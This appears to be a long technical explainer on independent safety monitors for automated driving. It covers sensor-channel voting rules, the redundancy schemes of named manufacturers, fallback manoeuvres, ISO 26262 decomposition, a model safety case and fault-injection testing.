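Digital signatures let the receiver check that a message came from an authorised device and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its content is true. A car whose lidar has been knocked out of alignment can send a correctly signed message that puts an obstacle in the wrong lane, and an attacker with a stolen authorised device could report an obstacle that does not exist. The receiver can reject impossible speeds or positions and compare messages from several senders. If it also requires its own camera to confirm an obstacle, the message cannot help when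 the camera has missed that obstacle.

### From a stopped car to a warned one

Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane and another approaches at 33.5 m/s (75 mph). The second car needs 116 m to stop, including its half-second response. If a warning takes T seconds to reach it, the car must be at least

33.5T + 116 metres

away when the first one stops. The table compares three routes. The radar's 16.2 seconds is ORR's measured average, while the other delays are assumptions.

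| Route | Delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The stopped car reports itself: 1 s to recognise the breakdown, 0.1 s for the radio | 1.1 s | 153 m |
| Roadside radar sends an automatic message: 16.2 s to detect, 1 s to deliver | 17.2 s | 692 m |
| The same, after an operator's video check of 30 s | 47.2 s | 1.7 km |

With 1,500 vehicles an hour in the lane, one arrives every 2.4 seconds. Before the automatic radar message arrived, about seven vehicles would pass the last point at which they could stop, and about 20 would pass it before the operator's message. The roadside channel does little for these vehicles, so they have to rely on their own sensors. It helps later traffic more, including a car that arrives ten minutes afterwards with its view blocked by a truck.

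Direct radio is fast enough in nearly all cases. At a range of 300 m, the approaching car receives the message 9 seconds before it would reach the stopped car and 5.5 seconds before it has to brake. But both cars must have compatible radios.

### Deployment and the meaning of silence

In most places, vehicles do not have the radios needed to exchange messages with each other. The United States proposed requiring them in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023. The Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules for the cellular version of the technology in November 2024. A federal plan from 2024 aimed to equip 20 percent of the National Highway System by 2028.

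The European Union has no requirement for cars either, after member states rejected a proposed set of common rules in 2019. Since that year, Volkswagen has fitted a Wi-Fi-based radio to some models, including the Golf, and road operators in Germany and Austria use compatible transmitters to warn of roadworks. China favours the cellular version. In 2024 it selected 20 cities and city groups for trials that connect vehicles with roadside sensors and shared computing platforms. The trials were planned to run until 2026.

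Low penetration limits what a monitor can conclude from the absence of a warning. Let π be the probability that a stopped car lies on the next stretch of road, and m the probability that a warning would arrive if there were one. If no warning arrives and false messages are negligible, the probability falls to

P(stopped car | no warning) = π(1 − m) / (1 − πm)

Suppose π is 10 in 10,000. If only one car in ten can report its own breakdown, m is at most 0.1, and receiving no report lowers the risk from 10 to 9 in 10,000 at best. With a roadside radar that eventually detects 85 percent of stopped cars, receiving no alert would lower it to 1.5 in 10,000, but only on a road that has the radar and after an alert would have had time to arrive.

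Many cars may pass an obstacle before one reports it. If 5 percent of cars can detect and report obstacles, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the first 20 to pass include at least one of them. Even if a car reports that it observed an area and lists no obstacle there, it may have missed one.

A monitor can use a warning from outside the vehicle to tighten the safety envelope, but it should not treat the absence of a warning as a reason to widen it. Regular status messages from a roadside unit at least let the monitor distinguish a working sensor that has found nothing from one that has lost power.

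## Deciding what the vehicle does when the channels disagree

An independent channel prevents a collision only if its output can change what the car does. The Volvo in Tempe had a separate braking system that might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber had switched it off. Even when a second channel is connected to the brakes, the rule for combining it with the first can cancel most of its benefit.

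### What each rule misses and what it brakes for

Suppose each channel misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles in the car's path and makes one false detection per 1,000 km of clear road. Treat each kilometre as one opportunity for a false detection, and say that two channels agree if both make one in the same kilometre. (This overstates chance agreement, because real false detections would also have to coincide in time and place.) With m for the miss rate, and assuming independence, the rules miss an obstacle with these probabilities:

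- brake if either of two channels reports: m²
- brake only if both report: 2m − m²
- brake if at least two of three report: 3m² − 2m³

For false braking, the first two formulas swap and the third stays the same. The common-cause columns assume that 5 percent of each channel's errors affect all channels at once, as in the earlier beta-factor example.

| Rule | Misses per million obstacles, independent | Misses, common cause | False brakings per million km, independent | False brakings, common cause |
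|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 51 | 2,000 | 1,950 |
| Both of two | 2,000 | 1,950 | 1 | 51 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 53 | 3 | 53 |
| One channel plus a cautious guard | 10 | 59 | 1,010 | 1,010 |

The guard in the last row is an asymmetric channel: it can make the car brake but cannot prevent braking. It reports only clear cases, so it misses 1 in 100 obstacles but makes only one false detection per 100,000 km. The common-cause figure is based on the assumption that the guard also misses 5 percent of the obstacles the main channel misses.

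If the car meets an obstacle every 1,000 km, one channel alone misses one obstacle per million kilometres. Adding an equally sensitive second channel under the "either" rule prevents nearly all of those collisions but adds 1,000 false brakings per million kilometres. This is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 false brakings cause an equally serious crash. The cautious guard prevents almost as many collisions and adds only ten false brakings over the same distance. If the channels share a common cause of failure, the guard's lower sensitivity hardly matters, because no setting of the guard would catch most of the remaining misses.

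Adding a third channel to the "either" rule increases false braking further. Mobileye said in a January 2025 talk that three channels triple false braking compared with a single sensor, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025).

Two-out-of-three voting keeps both kinds of error low, but it needs three working channels. If darkness or dirt disables the camera, the other two channels must both report, and the miss rate rises to 2,000 per million. If the camera is disabled on 1 percent of encounters, this adds about 20 misses per million to the 3 in the table.

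An assessor who reads that a channel has a veto should ask what it can veto. A veto over the planner's path adds braking, as the "either" rule does, while a veto over braking works like the "both" rule and makes missed obstacles more likely.

### Asking the camera to confirm the radar

Designers often let radar trigger hard braking only if the camera also detects something. Suppose the planner relies on camera data and misses 1,000 of a million obstacles, and an independent radar would report 999 of those. A monitor that requires camera confirmation would not brake in any of the 1,000 cases, because the camera missed them all. The requirement reduces false braking, but it keeps the radar from preventing any collisions caused by these misses. In a dependency graph, the requirement appears as an arrow from the camera network to the monitor.

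A separate network that uses the same images helps only partly. If it shares half of the planner's misses, it fails to confirm about 500 of the 1,000 obstacles. Lidar, a map of bridges, or several successive radar scans would be better sources of confirmation.

Another option is to brake on the radar report unless the camera network positively identifies a bridge at that position. If the network reports nothing, the vehicle still brakes. The network can still cancel the braking by mistaking a stopped truck for a bridge, but that is a more specific error than a miss.

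The car can also start with a mild response while it waits for confirmation. Synergistic Simplex grades its response by lane, and a designer could grade it by the number of channels that report an obstacle. At 75 mph, a car that waits two seconds for a second channel before it brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 177 m to stop, including the half-second response time. If it slows at 2 m/s² during those two seconds, it needs about 152 m.

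### The vote behind BMW's traffic-jam system

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified example, camera, lidar and radar each have a channel that tracks objects and checks a speed-dependent safe distance. If two of the three channels request emergency braking, the car brakes, even if the system that normally drives it has planned otherwise.

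They illustrate the vote with 1,000 pedestrian encounters, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the limited data, they estimate the miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. Two or more sensors then miss the same pedestrian with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete system without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops.

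The saving depends on the channels failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for "this first analysis" because the sensors work differently. If all three sensors shared 5 percent of the best sensor's misses, the result would be about 6 in 100,000, more than five times as high. All three channels use neural networks, which the developers train on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. This addresses one of the shared causes, but not rare objects or occlusion. The example also leaves out errors in the lane estimate, which comes from camera, map and satellite data. A wrong estimate could make all three channels ignore the same vehicle.

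The production car switches to a fallback trajectory when the safety constraints of at least two sensors are violated, so it does not always make a full emergency stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument for a much stricter target. They treat misses and false alarms separately, which they argue makes approximate independence more plausible. They conclude that demonstrating a mistake probability of one in a billion would take on the order of 100,000 test examples per sub-system instead of a billion. By the formula above, each of the three sub-systems could fail about 1.8 times in 100,000 and still meet the target. If 5 percent of those failures were shared, the shared failures alone would occur at about 900 times the target rate.

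### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme

Voting suits a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, but not deciding where the lane runs, because three systems may give three different answers. Two complete channels, as in Mobileye's True Redundancy, may also disagree, with nothing to determine which is right. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in the Mobileye presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose three roles instead. The primary system proposes a path, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If it is, the car follows that path; otherwise, it follows one from the fallback system.

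Mobileye's braking example gives the camera the primary role, radar the guardian role and lidar the fallback role. If camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must match one of them because there are only two possible answers. Mobileye points out that, for braking, this is the same as a two-out-of-three vote.

For other decisions, the car follows a bad path in three cases:

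- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its path.
- The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects its path, but the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its path and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two failures. If every system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the total probability is about 3ε², which agrees with the presentation's claim that the error is of order ε². For ε = 1 in 1,000, this is 3 in a million. If 5 percent of failures have a common cause, the total again rises, to about 53 in a million.

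Mobileye trains a separate system for each type of sensor, so the guardian and the fallback are learned as well. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz defend this choice with a synthetic example in which a single network trained on all inputs stays at an error of ε for a long time, while separately trained systems with a majority vote reach ε². The example assumes that sensor errors are independent, so it supports training the systems separately but provides no evidence that real sensors fail independently.

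When the camera misses a stopped car, only the guardian can reject the primary's path into it. If the radar software ignores stationary objects at high speed, as Ford's cruise control did, the guardian accepts that path. The vehicle then never consults the fallback, even if the lidar has correctly detected the stopped car. If the guardian does reject the primary's path, the scheme has no further check on the fallback's path.

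### Zoox's collision checker and NVIDIA's two stacks

Zoox's robotaxis have a second system that can overrule the planner. Zoox (2026) describes a collision check that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to judge whether the main system's planned trajectory is safe, and intervenes if it is not. The Next Web (2026) calls the arrangement unusual and describes the intervention as a veto. The checker can veto continuing to drive, so it can add braking that the main system did not request.

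According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, the collision avoidance system processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning, in parallel with the main software. The geometric part could report an object that the main networks have missed. The learned part might share labels or training data with the main networks, so an assessor would want to know whether the geometric part can trigger the brakes by itself. The system looks for obstacles along the intended path, which it presumably gets from the planner. A sensor fault could also affect both the collision avoidance system and the main software. Zoox's article gives no miss rate or false braking rate for the collision avoidance system.

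In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a driving system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs two software stacks in parallel. An end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into a driving path, does most of the driving. A conventional stack with separate perception, prediction and planning acts as a guardrail. According to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an evaluator decides whether to use the end-to-end model or hand over to the conventional stack.

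The second stack is called "conventional" because of how it is organised, but such stacks normally still use neural networks to find objects. Its explicit planning rules protect against a bad decision by the end-to-end model, but they protect against a car that model missed only if the second stack's perception detects it. The evaluator matters just as much, because if it switches to the second stack only when the end-to-end model's confidence appears low, that model stays in control when it misses a stopped car but its confidence is high.

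### When the car stops in a live lane

When a monitor finds the planned path unsafe, the vehicle usually brakes to a halt. On a motorway, the stopped car is then an obstacle that the vehicles behind it may fail to detect.

Two drivers died in October 2025 after their Teslas stopped on US freeways (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). On 6 October, a truck hit a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second truck. On 31 October, shortly after 3 a.m., a Ford pickup rear-ended another stopped Model 3 on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The reports list the driver-assistance system as "verified engaged" and the car's speed as zero.

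Nobody outside Tesla can tell from those reports why the cars stopped, because Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* calls false braking an obvious possible cause in the Florida case, but says the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car. The crashes are therefore evidence of how dangerous a stationary car is on a freeway, but not of how often false detections stop cars.

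The longer a car stays stopped after a false braking, the more likely another vehicle is to hit it. In a rough calculation with 1,500 vehicles an hour in the lane, 250 approach during a ten-minute stop. If 1 in 10,000 fails to react, the chance of a crash is about 2.5 percent. In the earlier example, the sensitive second channel added 1,000 false brakings for each collision it prevented. If each led to a ten-minute stop, they would cause about 25 crashes, while the cautious guard's ten false brakings would cause 0.25. A monitor on fast roads therefore needs a rule for releasing the brakes as well as one for applying them. For example, the rule could let the car continue once the channel that raised the alarm detects a clear path at close range.

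### What a safer fallback has to perceive

Moving out of traffic is safer than stopping in it, but the car must know more about its surroundings to do so.

| Fallback | What the car must know | What geometric detection can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | Its speed and the course of the lane | Neither, so it needs a wheel-speed sensor and a stored path |
| Continue slowly in the lane | The lane boundaries and whether the road ahead is clear | Solid obstacles ahead |
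| Pull onto the shoulder | Where the shoulder is, whether it is empty, and what is beside and behind the car | Solid obstacles, if sensors cover the sides and rear |
| Drive to the next exit | Almost everything that normal driving requires | Only part of it |

Even braking in the lane takes some steering. A car braking from 75 mph travels 116 m before it stops, and if it went straight on at a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, it would end up almost 7 m to the side.

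To reach the shoulder from a middle lane, the car has to cross in front of other traffic, and it should do this before it loses much speed. Suppose traffic in the next lane travels at 33.5 m/s, and its drivers respond within a second and then brake at 3 m/s². The car needs a gap of about 44 m behind it if it changes lanes at 20 m/s, and about 164 m if it has slowed to 5 m/s. The forward-facing sensors of a typical AEB system can't measure either gap.

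Preparing the fallback while the channels still agree reduces the need for new perception. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. The controller accepts a plan only if the vehicle could still reach a safe region within a fixed number of steps, allowing for a bounded error in perception. Assuming a large error bound makes the vehicle drive cautiously all the time, while a small one lets it drive more freely but triggers the fallback more often. A stored stopping path can still become unsafe when another vehicle moves into it, and it was never safe if perception had already missed an obstacle there. The independent channel therefore has to check the fallback path too.

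*SafetyNet* (2021) gives some idea of a fallback layer's drawbacks in normal driving. In simulation, adding one to a learned planner increased overly passive driving by 29.5 percent, though it reduced collisions by 95 percent and uncomfortable braking by 92 percent. Many of the layer's interventions came from conflicts with the predicted motion of other road users. An undetected road user has no predicted motion, so these results do not measure protection against missed detections.

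Aslam and colleagues plan to switch to a geometry-based detector, which would be a more independent fallback. It could guide a stop or a slow crawl past solid obstacles. But to cross two lanes and park on the shoulder, the car would still need to know where the lanes and the shoulder are, either from a map with reliable localisation or from a lane network that has not failed along with the rest of the learned perception.

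## Assigning integrity levels and writing the safety argument

A developer who gives a second channel access to the brakes must still convince an assessor that the result is safe enough. Under ISO 26262, the argument starts from a safety goal, for example that the car must not hit a stationary obstacle in its path. The goal's level, from ASIL A to D, depends partly on how easily the driver could prevent the crash. In the rating table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), life-threatening harm in a frequent situation is rated D if drivers could hardly prevent the crash, but only B if they could prevent it easily. A manufacturer that assumes an attentive driver can therefore give the same failure a much lower level, although neither driver in the BlueCruise crashes fitted that assumption.

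### Splitting a level D requirement

Requirements normally inherit the level of the goal they serve, but decomposition is an exception. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines it as giving redundant requirements to sufficiently independent elements to lower those requirements' levels. A level D requirement may become D and QM, C and A, or B and B. QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary quality processes are enough. The original level goes in brackets, so B(D) marks a level B element that serves a level D goal. As a rule of thumb, if QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the parts must add up to the original.

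Some published proposals fail this test. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for a level D function with a simpler monitor verified to a lower level, such as B. That split is valid only if the AI component also meets level B. If the component is unrated, the pair supports level B at most.

Each element must also be able to meet the original requirement alone, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. Decomposition does not relax the targets for random hardware failures, and independent reviews stay at the level of the original goal. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the standard's development, reports that the method is not always used fully as intended.

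Favaro and Piovesan (2011) work through a sound example of decomposition in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*. An electric motor is dangerous only if it starts while the vehicle is above a certain speed. They first try to put the control software and the safety check on one processor, but the two would share an operating system and memory, so they move the check to a small logic chip with its own clock and power supply. The chip reads its own speed sensor and disables the motor above that speed. They assign ASIL D to the chip and QM to the main processor.

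The split works because the chip needs only one fact, which it measures directly, and always has a safe response. A driving monitor needs the locations of obstacles, and its response, stopping, can be dangerous on a motorway.

### Showing that the elements are independent

ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent failures to support the claim of independence. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* distinguishes cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail, from common-cause failures, in which a single event makes several elements fail. "Freedom from interference" excludes only cascading failures that violate a safety goal, while independence excludes both kinds. A supplier's certificate of freedom from interference is therefore not enough for decomposition.

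The dependency table for the typical car is a good starting list for this analysis. An incomplete object list that reaches the monitor causes a cascading failure. Two networks trained on the same incomplete labels can have a common-cause failure even if no data passes between them. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) adds a less obvious example, a programming fault in a layer type that both networks use.

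But an analysis can follow ISO 26262 correctly and still miss a failure like the one in San Antonio. The standard covers malfunctions, and ISO states that it does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. Anyone who splits an obstacle detection requirement should therefore also analyze performance shortcomings between the sensor and the driving decision. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both resulting requirements keep the original level if the elements are not independent enough.

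### Three architectures

Suppose the goal of not hitting a stationary obstacle has level D. The table gives the level each design can support when the main perception system misses the obstacle.

| Monitor's source of obstacles | Proposed split | Level it can support | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main system's object list | Planner QM(D), monitor D(D) | That of the main perception, here QM | The list is complete |
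| Second learned channel | B(D) and B(D) | B at most on present evidence, if tests show little overlap | The networks rarely miss the same object |
| Geometric channel | Main system QM(D), geometric channel D(D) | Up to D within stated conditions | The conditions hold whenever the car relies on them |

When the monitor and the planner share an object list, the level D claim covers the monitor's arithmetic but not the hazard. The rating still provides some assurance against a bad decision by the planner, but the monitor depends on the list to meet the safety goal. The perception software that produces the list would therefore have to inherit level D, and nobody has rated it.

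*A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (2022) applies the second design to automatic emergency braking. The camera and its object detector might not reach the required level B, so the designers add a lidar with its own detector and give each channel A(B). The levels add up to B, but using two different sensors does not establish that the channels are independent. In the detector comparison described earlier, even the pair with the least overlap shared 36 percent of its errors. A level D claim would require each network to reach B and the two to fail together far less often than that pair did.

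Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) reached a similar view of driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They concluded that a single learned channel cannot meet the hazard rate for SIL 3, the second-highest level in the general standard. They advocated two channels, one using conventional image processing, but also accepted two differently trained networks. In either case, they required a statistical test of the channels' independence.

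The geometric channel's code can plausibly reach level D because it is short and has a precise specification. Everything else the channel needs must reach the same level, including the lidar, the speed measurement and the brake command. Manufacturers often develop automotive lidars only to level B. In that case, a designer could combine lidar and imaging radar, each with explicit detection rules and a B(D) rating, if an analysis shows they are independent. The function that recognises fog and slows the car must also meet level D, because the guarantee fails without it. This function is harder to specify than the geometry and may determine the level the whole channel can reach.

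All three designs must also meet the safety goal of not braking hard without reason. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, some types of unintended braking have level C, and some types of unwanted deceleration have level D. If either of two channels can brake, they are redundant for stopping at an obstacle but not for avoiding needless braking, because a false detection in one channel is enough to cause it. Each channel that can brake fully must therefore meet the full level for that goal. An unrated channel could still request gentle braking through a limiter that has the required level.

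### What the other standards add

| Standard | What it adds | What it leaves open for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards from performance gaps and foreseeable misuse, without a fault | How rarely perception may miss an obstacle |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | A safety process for AI in road vehicles, including its training data | Whether a learned channel can carry a high level |
| ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | Driver-assistance systems such as BlueCruise |
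| UL 4600, third edition 2023 | A structured safety case for autonomous products | Which architecture or miss rate is acceptable |
| IEEE 2846-2022 | The assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider | The values of those assumptions, and obstacles that perception misses |

Abbaspour and colleagues show that a hazard rated QM under ISO 26262 can still need assessment under ISO 21448. In their example, a car is on a road beside a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The hazard is rated QM because the situation is rare and the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability call for assessing the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, for example that the function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

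The standard gives minimal guidance on numbers, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*. Developers have to derive them, and a component requirement can be much looser than the overall target. Abbaspour and colleagues use an illustrative target of one undesired event per million kilometres but allow their location check one error per ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one every 1,000 km. The design meets the target only if no more than one in 1,000 of these errors leads to an undesired event. Their example, which they describe as a proof of concept, contains no evidence for this.

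ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a process that runs from AI-specific hazards through checks on training data to monitoring on the road. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough for a battery estimator because it has no complex sensors. A perception monitor also needs ISO 21448. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) concludes that even together, the standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep networks.

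The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies, but a third edition is in development. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expects the new edition to adapt the software part to machine learning. ISO lists that part as a Draft International Standard. Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, was still a working draft when ISO closed a comment period on 3 March 2026. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028 as the publication date.

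### Whether learned perception can carry a high level

On one side of this dispute, Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm propose to give each learned component measurable requirements, test it across the conditions it will meet, estimate the remaining risk, and tighten the requirements until the risk is acceptable. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* supports part of this approach. It reviews the software requirements of ISO 26262 and finds that many error-detection mechanisms, such as range checks, work as well for learned components as for programmed ones. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) summarises work by Burton and colleagues, who argue for a learned model's safety with contracts that guarantee certain behaviour if stated assumptions hold. BMW already sells cars with a traffic-jam system whose safety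 case relies on several learned channels.

Bansal, Sha and their co-authors argue that protection against missed obstacles should depend on software that engineers can verify. Jackson and colleagues argue for keeping learned perception out of the trusted part of the system because it has no complete specification and because the verification tools they reviewed in 2021 could not handle networks as large as those used in cars.

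The first side can answer that statistics make up for the missing specification, but high integrity levels require a great deal of data. ISO 26262's target for level D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. It sets no such target for perception, but if an assessor applied the same one, the rule of three would require 300 million hours of driving without a dangerous miss, and the same again after any retraining. A network can also improve its average results while still missing a rare and dangerous object, so good averages are not enough. Following a development process does not remove the need for redundancy either. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for software at level D.

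A better argument for learned perception is that the geometric path also depends on statistical evidence. No proof establishes how often a dark car returns too little light to be detected, or how reliably the monitor recognises spray. Geometric methods also cannot determine the colour of a traffic light, so allowing only non-learned software to carry a high integrity level would leave some hazards without any rated protection.

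For detecting solid obstacles in the path, the case for a non-learned channel is still stronger. It depends on few physical conditions, and engineers can test these one at a time with chosen targets and weather, whereas nobody can list the objects that a network has failed to learn. For reading traffic lights and judging pedestrians' intentions, no non-learned method is comparable to learned perception, and developers should claim only the integrity level that their measurements support.

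### A model argument

ISO 26262 defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows the system satisfies them, according to the glossary in Mohan (2018), *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*. The example safety case below is for a car with a geometric lidar channel whose beams are 0.1 degrees apart. The main claim is that in clear weather, at up to 75 mph, a miss by learned perception will not cause the car to hit a stationary obstacle at least 0.75 m high.

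| Subclaim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The channel reports every such obstacle in the path at 116 m or more | Detectability proof and range tests with dark targets | The proof omits the noise filter, and the road may return too little light at long range |
| The car can stop within 116 m | Brake tests and a measured worst-case response time | The calculation assumes braking at 6 m/s², which ice or worn tyres may prevent |
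| The car slows down before the channel's conditions fail | Tests in fog, in spray and with a dirty lidar window | No proof covers the recognition of bad weather |
| An error in learned perception cannot disable the channel or block its brake command | Dependent-failure analysis that includes performance gaps | The planned path comes from the main system |
| Hardware and software reach level D | Code verification, hardware failure rates and independent review | The lidar has only level B |
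| Needless braking is rare enough | Driving logs with every intervention, including those that caused no crash | The logs contain few kilometres in heavy spray |

Because of these gaps, the argument does not yet support a level D claim for the car. The developer could close the path gap by having the monitor calculate the swept space from wheel speed and steering angle. Closing the lidar gap requires new hardware or a second sensor. Until the developer has evidence that the car recognises bad weather, a lower speed limit would reduce the risk, but it would not raise the level.

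An assessor can test such an argument with the following questions:

- If the main object list were empty, would the monitor still brake for a stopped car?
- Which safety goal does the claimed level belong to, and what does its rating assume about the driver?
- Can each element meet the goal alone, including its sensors and its access to the brakes?
- Does the dependent-failure analysis cover shared labels, weather and rare objects as well as faults?
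- What detects that the monitor's physical conditions no longer hold, and at what level did engineers develop it?
- Which components can cancel, delay or weaken a braking request?
- How often does the monitor brake needlessly, and which channel's level covers that hazard?
- Do the data on joint misses come from the current software, and could the reference have missed the same objects?
- Which edition of each standard does the argument use, and what has changed since?

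## Testing that the monitor catches what perception missed

Engineers can directly test the most important claim in such a safety case by making learned perception miss a real obstacle and checking whether the monitor still stops the car. This method, called fault injection, requires the monitor to act in every run, so testers don't have to wait for perception to miss an obstacle on its own.

### Deleting an obstacle from perception's output

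The basic test has four steps:

1. Place a soft target, such as a foam car, in the lane on a closed road and drive towards it with the complete system running.
2. Delete the target from every output of learned perception, including the object list, the tracks and any map of occupied space.
3. Leave the monitor's own sensor data untouched. Record when the monitor detects the target, when it requests braking and when the brakes respond.
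4. Repeat the run without the deletion, then with the deletion but the monitor switched off, then with the deletion active and an empty lane.

The run with the monitor off confirms that the planner would have hit the target. Any braking in the empty lane counts as a false detection.

If engineers simulate a miss by deleting the car only from the planner's list, a monitor that reads the tracker will pass because the car is still there, whereas a real miss would have removed it from both. Deleting the car also doesn't affect the network's shared layers, so it can't expose the problem with lane boundaries in TransFuser++. To test for that problem, engineers can add glare or blur to the camera image until the network misses the car, since the degraded image may also disturb the lane estimate.

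The monitor passes only if it acts in time. In the 75 mph example, if it first requests braking at 100 m, which is 16 m too late, the car still hits the target at about 31 mph.

The crashes described earlier suggest further faults to inject, such as a report that arrives a second late, a class that keeps changing or a position in the wrong lane. Engineers then repeat the runs across the conditions in which the car will drive:

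| Factor | Example values |
|---|---|
| Speed | 20, 40, 60 and 75 mph |
| First clear view of the target | Beyond the safe distance, at 60 m after a car ahead swerves away, just over a hilltop |
| Target | Rear of a car, black car, side of a trailer, motorcycle, person lying down, tyre |
| Position | Centred, 40 cm into the lane, in the next lane |
| Light | Noon, low sun, unlit night |
| Weather | Dry, rain, spray, fog |

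These values give 2,592 combinations, too many for a test track. Simulation can cover most of them, but a simulated lidar may return cleaner echoes than a real one. Engineers can use a detectability model to choose the track tests, placing targets just inside its predicted limits, where an error in the model would show first. Ten successes in one combination rule out only miss rates above about 26 percent.

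### Replaying real misses

Injecting faults can make the monitor look better than it is. When a test deletes an obstacle from the perception output, as in Bansal and colleagues' simulations, the obstacle still reflects laser pulses normally. But when a network misses a car in fog, the fog may also degrade the monitor's lidar data.

Developers also need to test the monitor on real cases from driving logs in which perception missed an object. They replay the raw sensor data through the monitor and note when it would first have requested braking. They then use the car's speed and its distance from the object at that moment to calculate whether it could have stopped in time. The recording is less useful after that point because the real car would have slowed down. Misses that engineers used to tune the monitor should not count in the test.

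Suppose the monitor acts in time in 99 percent of injected perception misses but in only 80 percent of real ones (160 of 200), and 30 of the 40 failures happened in fog. More runs in clear weather would not reveal this weakness. The developer has to improve detection in fog or slow the car sooner when fog appears.

### Retraining can make the monitor less useful

Results from these tests can become invalid when the driving system changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in the CARLA simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained one neural network to drive a car and saved five versions of it, C1 to C5. The monitor used lidar, which the network did not, and detected obstacles without machine learning. It estimated their relative speed from two successive scans and braked if the car came too close to one.

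Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation.

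Coverage here means the share of the network's crashes that the monitor prevented. The table compares C2 and C5, the two safest versions without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 and C5 | Coverage, C2 and C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 and C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 and 0.29 | 76% and 57% | 0.120 and 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 and 0.32 | 73% and 54% | 0.130 and 0.147 |
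| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 and 0.51 | 75% and 60% | 0.173 and 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 and 0.55 | 74% and 60% | 0.192 and 0.220 |

C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it, at every level of traffic. With twice the vehicles, C5 caused 26 percent fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18 percent more with it. A developer who multiplied C5's crash rate without the monitor by the share of crashes the monitor had failed to prevent with C2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 percent below the actual figure of 0.174.

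In a made-up example, a monitor prevents 95 percent of crashes into stopped cars but only 20 percent of crashes into pedestrians who step out from behind vans.

| Version | Failures with stopped cars | Failures with pedestrians | Coverage | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| Retrained, pedestrian failures unchanged | 10 | 20 | 45% | 16.5 |
| Retrained, pedestrian failures increased | 10 | 30 | 39% | 24.5 |

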